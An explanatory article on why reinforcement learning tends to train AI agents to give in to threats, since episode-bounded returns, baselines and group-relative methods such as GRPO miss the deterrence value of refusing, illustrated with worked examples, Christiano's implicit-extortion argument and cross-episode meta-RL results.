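# How Reinforcement Learning Could Credit a Refusal with the Threats It Prevents

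## Threats, episodes and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers use it to train AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person or a company with little supervision. Some of those tasks expose the agent to threats from people or other agents. An agent that refuses a threat often suffers an immediate loss. The benefit of refusing, if there is one, is that fewer parties threaten agents of that kind afterwards, so it comes later or goes to other copies of the same agent. Getting that benefit into the training score is a form of credit assignment, which means working out which past actions caused a good or bad result so that training can reinforce the right ones.

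### What makes a threat work

A threatener demands something and promises harm if the other party refuses. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's agent gives in, Alice gets the market without spending anything. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she has wasted $100 and Bob is worse off too.

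The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished this kind of threat from a warning. A shop that promises to cut its prices if a competitor does so is only describing what it would do anyway. Schelling was interested in threats that the threatener would have no incentive to carry out, either before or after the refusal. Such threats are puzzling because their targets should ignore them. Once Bob has refused, the advertisements cannot win Alice the market, so a sensible Alice would keep her $100, and Bob knows this.

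Schelling's answer was commitment, in which the threatener arranges matters in advance so that backing down is impossible or worse for it than carrying out the threat. It might sign a contract with a third party, or delegate to a representative whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who could still have prevented an accident. If one driver speeds up until stopping is impossible, and lets the other driver see it, only the other driver can avoid the crash.

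*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is feasible, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000 from Bob. If he is sure she will press the button unless he pays, he loses $1,000 by paying and $10,000 by refusing. Paying is cheaper, and the same is true for every threat of this kind if he considers each one by itself.

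Reputation is probably the most familiar source of commitment. An exercise in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes professional kidnappers who free the hostage whenever someone pays and kill the hostage whenever someone does not, because they expect to be in business for years and want people to believe them. It also describes one-time kidnappers, who prefer to kill the hostage whether or not they are paid. Paying them does not save the hostage, so the arithmetic above assumes a threatener who carries out the threat if the target refuses and holds back if the target gives in.

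*Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a related case in which a mafia extorts a different business each day. The owners don't know whether the gang is reckless and kills anyone who offers only a small sum, or is calculating and would take what it could get. Newspapers report every murder, so a calculating gang has reason to act recklessly in order to be feared. The game has a different equilibrium if the owners collectively forget the past.

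Software may make it even easier to commit to a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the possibility that people would use AI-controlled weapons for coercion more often if they could make credible threats tied to complicated demands. These threats may be credible only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives a would-be threatener a reason to leave the decision to a machine.

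The target can have a reputation as well. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost a good deal more than $10,000, because it encourages others to try the same thing. A known habit of refusing discourages them. But Schelling insisted that the time to show obstinacy is before the threatener makes the commitment. Refusing afterwards cannot undo that threat, and the target suffers the harm.

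### How threateners choose whom to threaten

Threateners usually lose something by carrying out a threat, so they do better to target parties who are likely to give in. The clearest clue is what a target did last time. *Ransomware*, a leaflet from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that organisations that pay to recover data locked by malicious software are more likely to be targeted again. The leaflet is official advice and gives no figures, and how strongly real threateners respond to past payments is a separate empirical question.

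A threatener need not have met the target before, because information about who pays can spread. In the mafia example, gossip among business owners soon reveals who has handed over a large sum. According to *Refund and Recovery Scams*, an archived US consumer notice, fraudsters buy and sell "sucker lists" of people who have already lost money, which may include addresses and phone numbers. Military Consumer, a US government site, warns that the buyers then offer to recover the lost money for a fee. These are frauds rather than threats, but a list of companies whose AI agents had paid would be just as useful to an extortionist.

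An AI agent can also be tested through a copy, a method with no good human equivalent. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that an AI can be duplicated, made to forget what has happened to it, or examined through its code, and that it will not be able to tell a good enough simulation from reality. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) treats the ability to simulate as a change to the game itself, since a player who simulates another learns beforehand what the other will do.

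Such a test would require little. To measure how often a language model gives in, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios containing threats and put each one to the model 20 times. Anyone with access to the model behind a company's agent could do much the same before deciding whether to threaten the company. The results would probably be informative, since in preliminary trials some models seemed inclined never to give in, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Some of the models in the study date from 2023, so the frequencies are a poor guide to current agents, but the procedure would work on any model.

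A threatener who uses any of these routes learns how this agent or similar agents tend to respond to threats. In reinforcement learning, such a tendency is called a policy, and the difference between a policy and a single choice is important for what follows.

### Reinforcement learning in plain words

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard picture, in which an agent takes actions in an environment and may receive a numerical reward after each one. The agent's policy is its rule for how to act in every situation it could meet, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Refusing one demand is an action, while refusing all demands of that sort is part of a policy. Threateners can know only the policy in advance.

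Training is usually divided into episodes. An episode is a stretch of interaction that the training process scores as one unit, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user or an attempt to write a piece of software. When an episode ends, the environment resets. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) describes the next episode as beginning from a newly drawn starting state, with the agent typically resetting its internal state too. Only what the agent has learned is meant to carry over from one episode to the next.

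The score for an action is its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it within the episode. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for. If r₀ is the reward the action brings at once, r₁ the next reward, and so on, then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … (up to the last reward of the episode).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps later adds about 0.86 to the return. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also offers a more intuitive interpretation of γ, which is that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. Whatever the value of γ, the return includes no rewards after the episode ends, and the return from any later step is defined as zero.

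A large family of methods, known as policy gradient methods, turns returns into learning quite directly. The agent runs through an episode with its current policy. For each action it took, the method compares the return with a baseline, which is a reference level for how well things were likely to go. If the return beat the baseline, the method adjusts the policy to make that action more likely in that situation; if the return fell short, less likely. In symbols, the adjustment to the policy's internal settings is proportional to

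(G − b) × ∇ log π(a|s),

where b is the baseline, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and the ∇ term is the direction in which to move the settings so that this probability rises.

If an agent earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and succeeds at a certain kind of programming task six times in ten, a sensible baseline is 0.6. Subtracting it from the return makes a success count as +0.4 and a failure as −0.6, and the choices that led to each become correspondingly more or less likely. Researchers most often use the average return expected from the agent's current situation as the baseline. An action's advantage is its expected return minus that average. Subtracting the baseline makes learning less noisy without changing its average direction.

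Credit assignment is hard even inside one episode. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that each eventual success depends on a vast number of internal decisions. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem in language models, Zhang (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the model gets a single reward at the end, for a correct answer or a completed task. The simplest methods give the same credit to every token, or small chunk of text, that the model writes. An agent may take ten to a hundred or more turns, and if it fails because of one bad decision at turn 3, the dozens of good decisions after it get the same penalty as the bad one. Many newer methods try to divide the credit more finely, but the credit still comes from the outcome of the episode.

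### A worked example

A constructed example makes the problem with threats concrete. No experiment produced its numbers, which are simply chosen to keep the sums easy.

A company runs an agent that deals with one outside party per episode. Some episodes contain a threat, and the rest pass without incident. In a threatened episode, the threatener demands 3 units of money. If the agent pays, it loses 3 and nothing else happens. If it refuses, the threatener always carries out the threat and the agent loses 10. Paying is therefore better by 7 within any threatened episode.

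The probability that an episode contains a threat, the threat rate, depends on the agent's record:

threat rate = 0.05 + 0.75c,

where c is the share of recent threats that the agent paid. An agent that has lately paid every time faces threats in 80% of episodes. An agent that has lately paid none of them faces threats in 5%, which allows for a few threateners who never check the record or do not care about it.

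Once the record has caught up with the agent's behaviour, the two consistent policies compare like this:

| Policy | Threat rate | Loss per threat | Average loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 0.80 | 3 | 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Always refuse | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |

Over a thousand episodes, the paying agent faces about 800 threats and loses 2,400. The refusing agent faces about 50 and loses 500, even though it loses more than three times as much per threat.

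The gap of 1.9 per episode is the difference between two larger amounts. If threats kept coming at the paying agent's rate of 0.8, an agent that refused them all would lose 8 per episode, 5.6 more than the paying agent. But refusing lowers the threat rate to 0.05 and the loss to 0.5, a reduction of 7.5. This reduction is the deterrence benefit, meaning the losses avoided because a policy of refusing lowers the threat rate. Subtracting 5.6 from 7.5 gives 1.9.

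Refusing does better as long as fewer than 24% of the refusing agent's episodes contain a threat, since 0.24 × 10 is 2.4. The result therefore does not depend on the exact figure of 0.05, but it does depend on refusing consistently. An agent that pays half the time settles at a threat rate of 0.425 and loses about 2.76 per episode. This is worse than either policy in the table, because the agent still receives many threats and suffers the full harm from half of them.

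The ordinary return includes none of this because it stops at the reset, before the threats that a refusal prevents would have arrived. Training would need a different signal to reflect the refusing policy's advantage of 1.9 per episode.

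## What a return that ends at the reset leaves out

Suppose the agent in the example starts to pay slightly more often. It then loses less on each threat but soon receives more threats. The return in ordinary training includes the smaller loss per threat but not the additional threats, so every move towards paying counts as an improvement.

### Two ways for average performance to change

Average performance across many episodes depends on how the episodes begin and on how well the agent does from each beginning. Write d(s) for the share of episodes that begin in situation s, and v(s) for the return the agent can expect from there. Then

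J = Σ d(s) × v(s),

where J is average performance and Σ adds up all the possible starting situations. The example has only two, a threatened start and a quiet one.

Policy gradient methods try to follow the gradient of J, which is the rate at which J changes as the policy's settings change. If the policy affects both d and v, the product rule of calculus splits the gradient into two terms:

∇J = Σ d(s) × ∇v(s) + Σ v(s) × ∇d(s).

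The term with ∇v, the handling term, measures how much better the agent handles the starting situations it is given. The term with ∇d, the frequency term, measures how the mix of starting situations changes. Standard policy gradient methods estimate only the handling term.

This omission is harmless in most tasks. A chess program faces the same opening position however it plays, so ∇d is zero and the frequency term vanishes. More generally, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the rules for how the environment changes affect what the agent experiences but do not depend on the policy's settings. They therefore drop out of the gradient, and the agent can improve by trial and error without a model of how the world works. This independence fails when threateners check the agent's record or test a copy of it, because the policy then affects whether they threaten it.

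A return that ends at the reset leaves out only the refusal's effects after the reset. If an early refusal discouraged the same party from making more demands later in the episode, the return would include that benefit, and the refusal would get credit for it.

Thomas, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *Classical Policy Gradient*, derived the same split for the situations an agent passes through within an episode. They examined a common shortcut in which programmers discount later rewards when computing a return but do not discount the updates for later actions. The resulting update closely resembles the handling term, so it does not properly account for how a change of policy changes the situations the agent reaches.

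How much this matters varies a great deal. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives a small example in which it leads to the worst possible result. A single setting controls the agent's choice between two options at every step. At the first step, option A gives a reward of 1 and option B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while B gives 2 but leads to −100. With a discount factor of 0, the pull towards B at the second step is twice as strong as the pull towards A at the first, so training drives the agent to choose B at every step. Its total is −99, when always choosing A would have earned 99. The example is artificial, though. All eight popular algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed take the shortcut, and such methods work well in practice.

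Researchers call a setting "performative" when the environment reacts to the policy itself. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning, and *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derived a corrected gradient, which adds terms to the classical one for how the rewards and the environment's behaviour shift with the policy. The second paper's motivating example is a bank whose loan approval rate gradually changes the credit scores of later applicants. A lending policy that ignores this effect earns less on average than one that allows for it.

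Basu and colleagues also tested their method in a simulated grid world that reacted to the agent. After 1,000 rounds of training, it reached an average return of about 18, while an older method designed to settle on a stable policy stayed near 0. They tested only small problems, and they say this grid world is the only benchmark available. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) derives the same kind of two-part gradient for programs that classify data, so this kind of gradient is not specific to reinforcement learning.

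Unlike the ordinary formula, the corrected formula requires knowing how fast the environment changes when the policy does. For threats, that rate depends on how threateners respond to the policy, and no single episode contains this information.

### The two terms in the example

Let c now stand for the probability that the agent pays when threatened, and suppose that its record has caught up with its behaviour. The formula for the threat rate carries over, and the average loss per threat is 3c + 10(1 − c), which simplifies to 10 − 7c. So

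J = −(0.05 + 0.75c) × (10 − 7c).

To find the handling term, hold the threat rate fixed. Paying saves 7 compared with refusing, so J improves with c at the rate

7 × threat rate = 7 × (0.05 + 0.75c).

This is positive for every value of c, so the handling term always points towards paying.

Training estimates this term one episode at a time. An agent that pays half the time loses 6.5 in an average threatened episode, so a sensible baseline there is −6.5. Paying returns −3, which is 3.5 above the baseline, and refusing returns −10, which is 3.5 below it. So every threatened episode moves the agent towards paying, whichever choice it made.

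To find the frequency term, hold the loss per threat fixed. The threat rate rises with c at the rate 0.75, and each extra threat costs 10 − 7c on average, so the frequency term is

−0.75 × (10 − 7c).

This is negative for every value of c, so it points towards refusing. The table gives both terms for several policies. A positive total means paying more often would improve average performance.

| Probability of paying (c) | Handling term | Frequency term | Total | Average loss per episode |
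|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | −7.50 | −7.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.66 | −6.19 | −4.53 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 | 2.98 | −4.88 | −1.90 | 2.76 |
| 0.68 | 3.92 | −3.93 | −0.01 | 2.93 |
| 0.90 | 5.08 | −2.78 | 2.30 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 5.60 | −2.25 | 3.35 | 2.40 |

An agent that learns from the handling term alone drifts towards always paying, wherever it starts. Mandal and colleagues call a policy performatively stable if it is the best response to the environment it has produced, and performatively optimal if it is best after accounting for how the environment responds to it. Always paying is performatively stable because paying is cheaper than refusing when threats arrive in 80% of episodes.

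Always refusing is performatively optimal here, but not stable. If threats stayed at 5% of episodes, a refusing agent that switched to paying would cut its average loss from 0.5 to 0.15, but the saving would last only until threateners noticed.

Mandal and colleagues show that the two kinds of policy can differ even in a problem with one situation and two actions. In their example, the more often the agent chooses action A, the lower A's reward and the higher B's. Always choosing B is stable and earns an average reward of 0.5 per step. Choosing A a quarter of the time earns a higher average, even though A gives less reward than B at every step.

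### Why a frequent payer drifts towards paying even with the right gradient

Adding the two terms gives 10.5c − 7.15, which is zero at c ≈ 0.68. Refusing slightly more often improves average performance when c is below that value, and paying slightly more often improves it when c is above. The policy at c ≈ 0.68 is therefore the worst in the example, with an average loss of 2.93 per episode.

So a learner that followed the correct gradient could still end up with the wrong policy. If it began by paying 90% of threats, it would move to paying all of them, and its average loss would fall from 2.68 to 2.4. Refusing more would beat that only once c fell below about 0.36, and the learner would have to pass through the worst policies in the table to get there. Its first small steps towards refusing would raise its loss, so a method that improves by small steps would turn back.

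Deterrence is worth little to an agent that nearly always pays, because it would have lost only slightly more than 3 to each threat it avoids. It also receives a threat in most episodes, so refusing a little more often affects many threats, and the agent loses 7 more each time it refuses instead of paying. An agent that nearly always refuses is in the opposite position, since it receives few threats and loses nearly 10 to each one.

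The turning point depends on the numbers, particularly the size of the demand. If the threatener demanded 6 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged, the total would be negative at every value of c, and the correct gradient would lead any learner to refuse. A learner can get stuck paying only when the demand is below about 5.2, so a threatener who wanted to keep an agent paying would do well to ask for modest sums.

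The starting point of training also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues found that language models differed widely in how readily they gave in to threats, so different models could start on different sides of the turning point.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studied when a learner can avoid getting stuck like this. They added a bonus for keeping the policy random, as many reinforcement learning methods do. They proved that any point where the corrected gradient is zero is the best policy under the score that includes the bonus, provided the bonus is large enough compared with the environment's reaction.

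The same remedy works in the threat example. If average performance includes a bonus of 2.625 times the entropy of the agent's choice (a standard measure of randomness), the trap disappears, and a learner that follows the full gradient ends up paying about 8% of threats wherever it starts. But because it still pays occasionally, it loses about 1.06 per episode instead of 0.5. The learner would also still need the frequency term, which the bonus doesn't supply.

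### Quiet episodes, baselines and parallel copies

The deterrence benefit also goes missing in three other ways, all of them consequences of how training compares one episode with another.

The benefit of refusing appears in episodes where no threat arrives. But training can only adjust the choices the agent made in the episode it is scoring, and an episode without a threat contains no decision to pay or refuse. Suppose a developer subtracted the average return across all episodes from each episode's return. For an agent that pays half the time, that average is −2.76. An episode without a threat returns 0, so it would count as +2.76, and the credit would go to whatever the agent happened to do, such as answering a routine enquiry. In episodes with a threat, a payment would count as −0.24 and a refusal as −7.24. Training would discourage both, but refusing far more, and the average movement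 towards paying would be exactly the same as without the subtraction.

The more usual baseline, the return expected from the current situation, has a different problem. Once a threat has arrived, this baseline equals −(10 − 7c), which does not depend on the threat rate. Two agents that pay equally often have the same baseline even if one receives a threat every day and the other receives one a year. A refusal therefore earns no credit for having made threats rare.

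Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training language models. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) explains that GRPO runs several attempts from the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. This average estimates the value of that one prompt. If the prompt contains a threat, every attempt begins after the threat has been made, so the rewards can't measure what avoiding it would have been worth.

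If an agent refuses 95% of the time and attempts the same threat eight times, all eight attempts refuse in about two groups out of three. Each then earns −10, which equals the group average, so the refusals get no reinforcement. In most of the other groups, a single attempt pays. The average is then −9.125, so the payment counts as +6.125 and each refusal as −0.875.

Scoring the steps within each attempt more finely does not help. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes comparing attempts at the same task as the standard way to train agents on long tasks. It improves on this by rerunning a task's acceptance checks after every turn and crediting the turns that made progress. On one set of tests, the smallest model completed 4.1 percentage points more tasks with this method than with the best method that scored only the final outcome. But the checks examine the state of the task,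 which contains no trace of a threat that an outsider decides not to make next month.

Training prompts also tend to come from a fixed collection. If 5% of them contain threats, the agent meets threats 5% of the time however it behaves. The frequency term is then zero during training and matters only once a company deploys the agent among people who can react to it.

A developer might try to make the benefit arrive sooner by running many copies of the agent at once, so that one copy's refusal protects the others in the same batch. If the copies share the benefit equally, comparing their rewards with one another cancels it out. Suppose four copies each face a threat, three pay and one refuses, and the refusal raises each copy's reward by 4. Before counting this benefit, refusing gives a copy 7 less reward than paying, but the benefit totals 16 across the group, so the refusal is clearly worthwhile.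 The table shows how the comparison scores it.

| | Refuser's reward | Each payer's reward | Group average | Refuser's score | Each payer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit | −10 | −3 | −4.75 | −5.25 | +1.75 |
| All four copies gain 4 | −6 | +1 | −0.75 | −5.25 | +1.75 |
| Only the three payers gain 4 | −10 | +1 | −1.75 | −8.25 | +2.75 |

The scores in the first two rows are identical, so training proceeds as if the refusal had helped nobody. The result is worse in the last row, where only the other copies benefit and the refuser's score falls because it helped them.

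*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proved the general result. The true gradient weights an attempt's effect on the rest of its group by +1, while GRPO weights it by −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of attempts in the group. The penalty for helping others shrinks as groups grow, but it never becomes a credit. If every member receives the same reward, that reward drops out, whatever the size of the group.

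Gao and colleagues studied rewards for giving varied answers, not threats, but their experiments show that the effect is large enough to change what a model learns. They trained a language model to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions, with two attempts per question. GRPO made the model converge on the majority answer, and the model's squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 after.

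Moving the copies that benefit into different groups would not solve the problem. A benefit that reaches every attempt in another group raises each attempt's return and the group's average by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes the benefit.

### Christiano's argument about implicit extortion

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued in *Implicit extortion* that reinforcement learning agents are especially easy to exploit in this way. The extortionist need not announce a threat, because the target learns from experience that harm follows whenever it fails to do what the extortionist wants. For example, the extortionist might request $100 every day and launch a cyberattack on any day when the target does not pay. A person would see at once that this was extortion, but a learning program might learn only that paying works best.

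Some extortion would be hard for anyone to detect. Christiano imagines an extortionist that organises a smear campaign every time a company changes its product. To the company, this might look just like customers who dislike change.

The extortionist's costs depend on how often the target refuses. Once the target has learned to pay, it refuses only when it explores, which means trying something other than its usual choice to see what happens. Christiano assumes that this happens 10% of the time, which he considers a high rate for complicated decisions. An attack costs the extortionist $500 and does $150 of damage to the target. If the extortionist asks for $100 ten times, the target pays nine times and refuses once. The extortionist collects $900, spends $500 on the attack and keeps $400. Each refusal costs the target $150 and each payment only $100, so the target learns from experience to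 keep paying.

According to a rough condition from Christiano, this kind of extortion can be profitable if the extortionist's gain per dollar the target gives up, multiplied by the damage done per dollar spent on attacks, is larger than the exploration rate. Here the gain is 1 and the damage is 0.3, so the product is 0.3, well above the exploration rate of 0.1. At the fixed price of $100, the extortionist breaks even when the target refuses one request in six. If the target explored only 1% of the time, 100 requests would bring in a profit of $9,400.

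A target that has not yet learned to pay is harder to exploit, because it would refuse often and the extortionist would have to carry out many attacks. Christiano suggests that the extortionist could start by sending the target $20 every time the target sends it $10, then gradually reduce the reward and introduce the punishment once paying has become a habit. The learner has the same reason to pay whether it gains a reward or avoids a punishment.

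Christiano accepts that paying is a mistake if extortionists choose their targets by past behaviour, because each payment then has bad consequences later. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory, judging each act by its effects, would refuse in that case. But he claims that the harm from paying appears on a longer timescale than the one on which training adjusts the policy, and that it is "basically impossible" for a reinforcement learning algorithm to connect the harm to the payment.

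In the worked example, suppose threateners look at the last 100 threats against an agent that pays half the time. One extra refusal lowers the share of paid threats by 0.01 until another 100 threats have pushed it out of the record, which takes about 235 episodes. During that time it reduces the expected loss by about 0.05 per episode, for a total saving of roughly 11.5, more than the 7 the agent gave up by refusing. But ordinary returns in this example vary between episodes with a standard deviation of about 4, so a saving of 0.05 is very hard to detect. A learner that updated its policy every 50 episodes would also make four updates before the whole saving arrived, and ordinary training would push it towards paying at each one.

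"Basically impossible" is still a strong conclusion for an argument without an experiment behind it. The calculation supports the weaker claim that the signal is faint and late, but it does not settle whether a longer return could recover that signal.

Christiano adds that the weakness is not limited to policy gradient methods. A program that learns a model of the world and plans with it would learn that failing to pay causes an attack, and would plan to pay. Evolution also works by trial and error, but Christiano thinks it mostly escapes extortion because few extortionists can plan over many generations of their target. Bacteria are an exception. When some of them develop resistance to one antibiotic, doctors take extra trouble to wipe them out with another, which in effect punishes resistance.

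### How a threat differs from rain

One of several readers who objected in the comments under the post thought the underlying fault was that basic reinforcement learning treats agents as part of the environment. It has no separate ways to represent rain, which comes from clouds, and water balloons, which come from a mischievous boy. The reply was that agents are made of atoms like everything else and need no special treatment, and that the learner fails because it overlooks the long-term and logical consequences of being the kind of agent that pays. The reader answered that people find concepts such as "agent" and "extortion" very useful, even if a simpler theory could in principle do without them.

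Another reader doubted that there was any difference to explain, since people carry umbrellas and pay for things because they have learned what happens when they don't. The reader offered two awkward cases, a restaurant that withholds a hamburger unless the customer pays $5 and someone who will lock a customer's storage unit unless the customer pays $60.

The reply was that a threatener makes a threat because it expects the target to change its behaviour, while rain falls whether or not anyone would respond with an umbrella. The thread also included a test for telling extortion from trade. Being expected to pay makes you worse off with extortionists but better off with trading partners.

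The frequency term expresses this test as a number. The chance of rain does not depend on anyone's umbrella policy, so the term is zero. If the 3 in the worked example were the loss from carrying an umbrella and the 10 were the loss from getting soaked, carrying one whenever it rained would be right however often that happened. Sellers make more offers to people who buy, and a good offer leaves the buyer better off, so for hamburgers the term is positive and favours paying. People who pay to keep their storage units unlocked attract more demands of the same kind, and each demand leaves them worse off than if nobody had made it, so the term is negative. Ordinary training leaves the term out in all three cases. This gives the right answer for rain, undervalues a reputation as a good customer, and can give a badly wrong answer for threats.

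Another objection was that extortion of this kind demands patience, so it was unclear who the extortionists would be if reinforcement learning cannot handle long-term consequences. Christiano's answer included humans, AI systems trained to imitate humans, and reinforcement learning agents whose reward functions encourage extortion. The reader then worried that influence would shift towards whichever systems could plan further ahead. Christiano agreed to weaken his claim that the effects of implicit extortion "should wash out in the long run" to say that it doesn't seem to have a big effect.

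Humans resist extortion partly through vindictiveness, and one reader asked whether this counted against the popular idea that humans are reinforcement learners. The reply was that the idea is plausible only with a very carefully constructed reward function. Designers could make an agent vindictive by changing its reward, but the vindictiveness would then come from the reward, and Christiano's argument would no longer apply.

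One reader proposed a simple experiment to see which algorithms learn to give in to extortion. In a small simulated world, an extortionist could reduce both players' rewards by 100, and its target could give up 10 to raise the extortionist's reward by 100. With these payoffs, the extortionist would gain on average if the target gave in more than half the time.

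## The view that a longer return is enough

Christiano's argument depends on training adjusting the policy before the harm from paying shows up. One reply is that deterrence is just another late reward, which reinforcement learning routinely handles, as when a chess program learns to give up a piece for a win forty moves later. On this view, training misses deterrence only because the return stops at the reset, and extending the return into later episodes would be enough for the ordinary algorithm to credit refusals.

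The number to change is the boundary discount, the weight that training gives the next episode's rewards when scoring an action in this one. An ordinary reset sets it to 0. Discounting within the episode is usually not the obstacle. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training language models for long tasks, developers typically set the discount factor to 1 when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, so rewards keep their full weight until the reset.

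### The threshold in the worked example

Suppose the threateners in the worked example remember only what the agent did the last time it received a threat. After a payment, 80% of episodes contain a threat, and after a refusal, 5% do. The rate stays the same until the agent responds to another threat. The agent still loses 3 by paying and 10 by refusing.

An agent that pays now and goes on paying loses 3 at once and an average of 2.4 in every later episode. An agent that refuses now and goes on refusing loses 10 at once and 0.5 in every later episode. Refusing therefore costs 7 more today and saves 1.9 per episode from then on. If β is the boundary discount, the next episode's saving has weight β, the one after that β², and so on, so the savings add up to

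1.9 × β / (1 − β).

This is larger than 7 when β is larger than 7/8.9, or about 0.79.

| Boundary discount | Later savings from refusing | Savings minus the 7 lost now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary reset) | 0 | −7 |
| 0.6 | 2.85 | −4.15 |
| 0.79 | 7.15 | +0.15 |
| 0.9 | 17.1 | +10.1 |
| 0.99 | 188.1 | +181.1 |

Murphy interprets a discount factor as the chance that the interaction continues. On this interpretation, the boundary means that refusing is worthwhile if, after each episode, there is at least a 79% chance that the agent will deal with the same pool of threateners in another episode.

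The threshold depends heavily on how much harm the threatener can do. If a carried-out threat reduced the agent's reward by 5 instead of 10, a boundary discount of 0.48 would be enough. If it reduced the reward by 30, the agent would need 0.97. Above 48, no discount would be enough, because the few threats that reach a refusing agent would then reduce its reward more than always paying would.

An agent that habitually pays these threateners is not stuck. The longer return favours even a single refusal once β passes 0.79, because one refusal postpones the next threat from about 1.25 episodes away to about 20. At a boundary discount of 0.9, refusing once and then going back to paying gives up 7 and saves about 14. The trap described earlier came from threateners who look at many past threats, and a longer return does not remove that trap because it supplies, at best, the correct gradient.

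### Counting all later episodes equally

As β approaches 1, the discounted losses of both policies grow without bound. Multiplying each total by 1 − β gives a weighted average loss per episode, which approaches the plain average over an endless run. The average-reward criterion ranks policies by this plain average, so it ranks refusing (a loss of 0.5 per episode) well above paying (2.4).

A single action cannot change an average over infinitely many episodes. To credit individual actions, a learner instead adds up how much better or worse than average later episodes turn out. For an agent that otherwise always pays, a refusal postpones the next threat by 18.75 episodes on average. The agent would have lost 2.4 in each of those episodes, so it loses 7 by refusing but avoids losing 45.

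Deterrence may fade, and two kinds of fading have very different effects under the average-reward criterion. In the first, threateners have some chance of forgetting the last refusal after each quiet episode, which returns the threat rate to 0.8. A refusing agent must then renew its reputation more often. Refusing is still better if threateners remember a refusal for more than 3.5 episodes on average. If they remember for ten, the refusing agent loses about 1.3 per episode, compared with 0.5 if they never forget. An agent trained with a boundary discount would need a discount of about 0.85 to learn to refuse.

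In the other kind, deterrence ends for good. Suppose refusals discourage threats for a thousand episodes, after which threateners stop checking records and 80% of episodes contain a threat whatever the agent does. Refusing saves about 1,900 over the first thousand episodes, but the criterion gives this saving no weight because no finite stretch affects an average over endless episodes. It ranks always paying above always refusing, and it gives the same score to an agent that refuses for the first thousand episodes and then pays as to one that always pays. A boundary discount of 0.99 does better here because it gives the thousandth episode a weight of only about 0.00004, so it favours refusing at the start almost as strongly as if deterrence were permanent.

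Actual training runs have to be finite. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to a plain average in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They gave a language model three consecutive episodes of the same puzzle or game and rewarded it for the number it completed, with no discount between episodes. They stopped at three because the model had to keep the whole history in its context window, which held about 32,000 tokens.

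That limit matters less for threats. The model in this experiment had to remember earlier episodes to use what it had learned from them, but an agent that refuses a threat can forget doing so and still receive fewer threats later, as long as the threateners remember. Training can therefore sum rewards over many more episodes than the agent can recall.

### Language models trained across several episodes

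The most detailed work on language models trained in this way is about exploration, which, like refusal, involves a loss now and a benefit in a later episode. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced LaMer, a method that gives a model up to three successive attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and it can read its earlier attempts and reflections during the next one. The series ends as soon as an attempt succeeds.

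The return for an action is

G = g + γ_traj × g′ + γ_traj² × g″,

where g is the discounted reward from that action to the end of the current attempt, and g′ and g″ are the discounted rewards of the next two attempts. The factor γ_traj is a boundary discount under another name. Its default value in LaMer is 0.6. A second discount factor, γ_step, applies within each attempt.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared LaMer with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. The tasks included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, MineSweeper, and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the model must find a suitable product. LaMer and the ordinary methods used the same number of attempts per training update. The table gives success rates in per cent.

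| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three attempts | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

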